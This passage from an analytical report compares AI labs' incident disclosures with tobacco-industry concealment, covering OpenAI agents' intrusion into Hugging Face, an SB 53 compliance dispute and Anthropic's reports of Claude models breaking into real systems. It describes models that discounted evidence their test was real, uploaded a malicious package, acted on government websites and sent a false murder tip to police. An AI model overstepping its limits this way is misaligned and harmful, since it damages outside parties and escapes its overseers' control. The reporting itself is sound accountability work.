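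OpenAI disputed this, Fortune reported. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only when high cybersecurity ability was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no evidence of the second ability. It conceded that the wording was unclear but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The allegation is serious but unproven. It depends on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote, and a company that drafts its own rules can often find a lenient reading of them. The dispute shows one benefit of making developers publish their frameworks. An outside group with no access to OpenAI's files could compare the framework with the document released alongside the model and make a specific accusation. Nobody could have done that with a cigarette company in 1963. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the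 group could do little more than complain.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

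Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. That timing is consistent with Anthropic checking its own records after a rival's admission, or deciding that an admission would now do it less harm. Either would be very different from the cigarette makers' agreement to keep a united front. The timing also means that Anthropic's disclosures are not independent evidence of what a company does when it is not under scrutiny.

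On October 9 Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved cases. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

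The Philadelphia case is small, but it is the best comparison with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had security staff, detailed logs and an obvious intruder, and it raised the alarm within days. The police had a message that looked like spam, so they had no reason to investigate and depended on Anthropic to find its own mistake, which took about two months. A false tip that hurt nobody does not fit any of SB 53's four categories, so the law set no reporting deadline.

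### Days compared with decades

JAMA's studies of the Brown & Williamson papers appeared 32 years after Yeaman's memo on nicotine. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after finding evidence of it, though this is the comparison most favorable to OpenAI. About 56 days before the announcement, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet, and the public learned of those early signs only in August. That delay was still less than three months, or under 1 percent of the delay for the nicotine memo.

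SB 53's reporting duty did not directly contribute to this speed, since the state concluded that the duty did not apply. Other laws had some influence. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI could expect investigators to ask whose agents they were, and staying silent would have exposed it to worse lawsuits than disclosing did. The law mattered more in the autumn, when the attorney general's subpoenas and the governor's recommendations kept up the pressure for details OpenAI had not volunteered.

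The outside victim probably mattered most. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and KQED reported that it shut down the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI made the connection. Its investigators also found the address of an OpenAI server in the evidence. OpenAI would have had great difficulty hiding its part for long, even if it had wanted to. A smoker with lung cancer had no comparable record and could not tell from the illness what a tobacco company's laboratory knew.

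OpenAI's own choices explain much of the rest. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, went public the next day, and disclosed that an unreleased research model was involved, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. It also arranged for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But a company can admit an accident more easily than it can admit that its product kills regular customers. Admitting the accident embarrassed OpenAI and somewhat delayed its research, whereas Yeaman's finding threatened Brown & Williamson's entire business.

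These intervals are hard to compare. The tobacco figure comes from papers that became public decades later under court order, while the AI figures come from incidents that companies or their victims have already disclosed. Undisclosed incidents are missing from the AI figures, just as Yeaman's memo would have been missing from a history of the cigarette industry written in 1964. The AI incidents most like the memo would be those that had no outside victim or whose victim never noticed. If the attorney general's figure is right, many of OpenAI's 80 losses of control may be of that kind.
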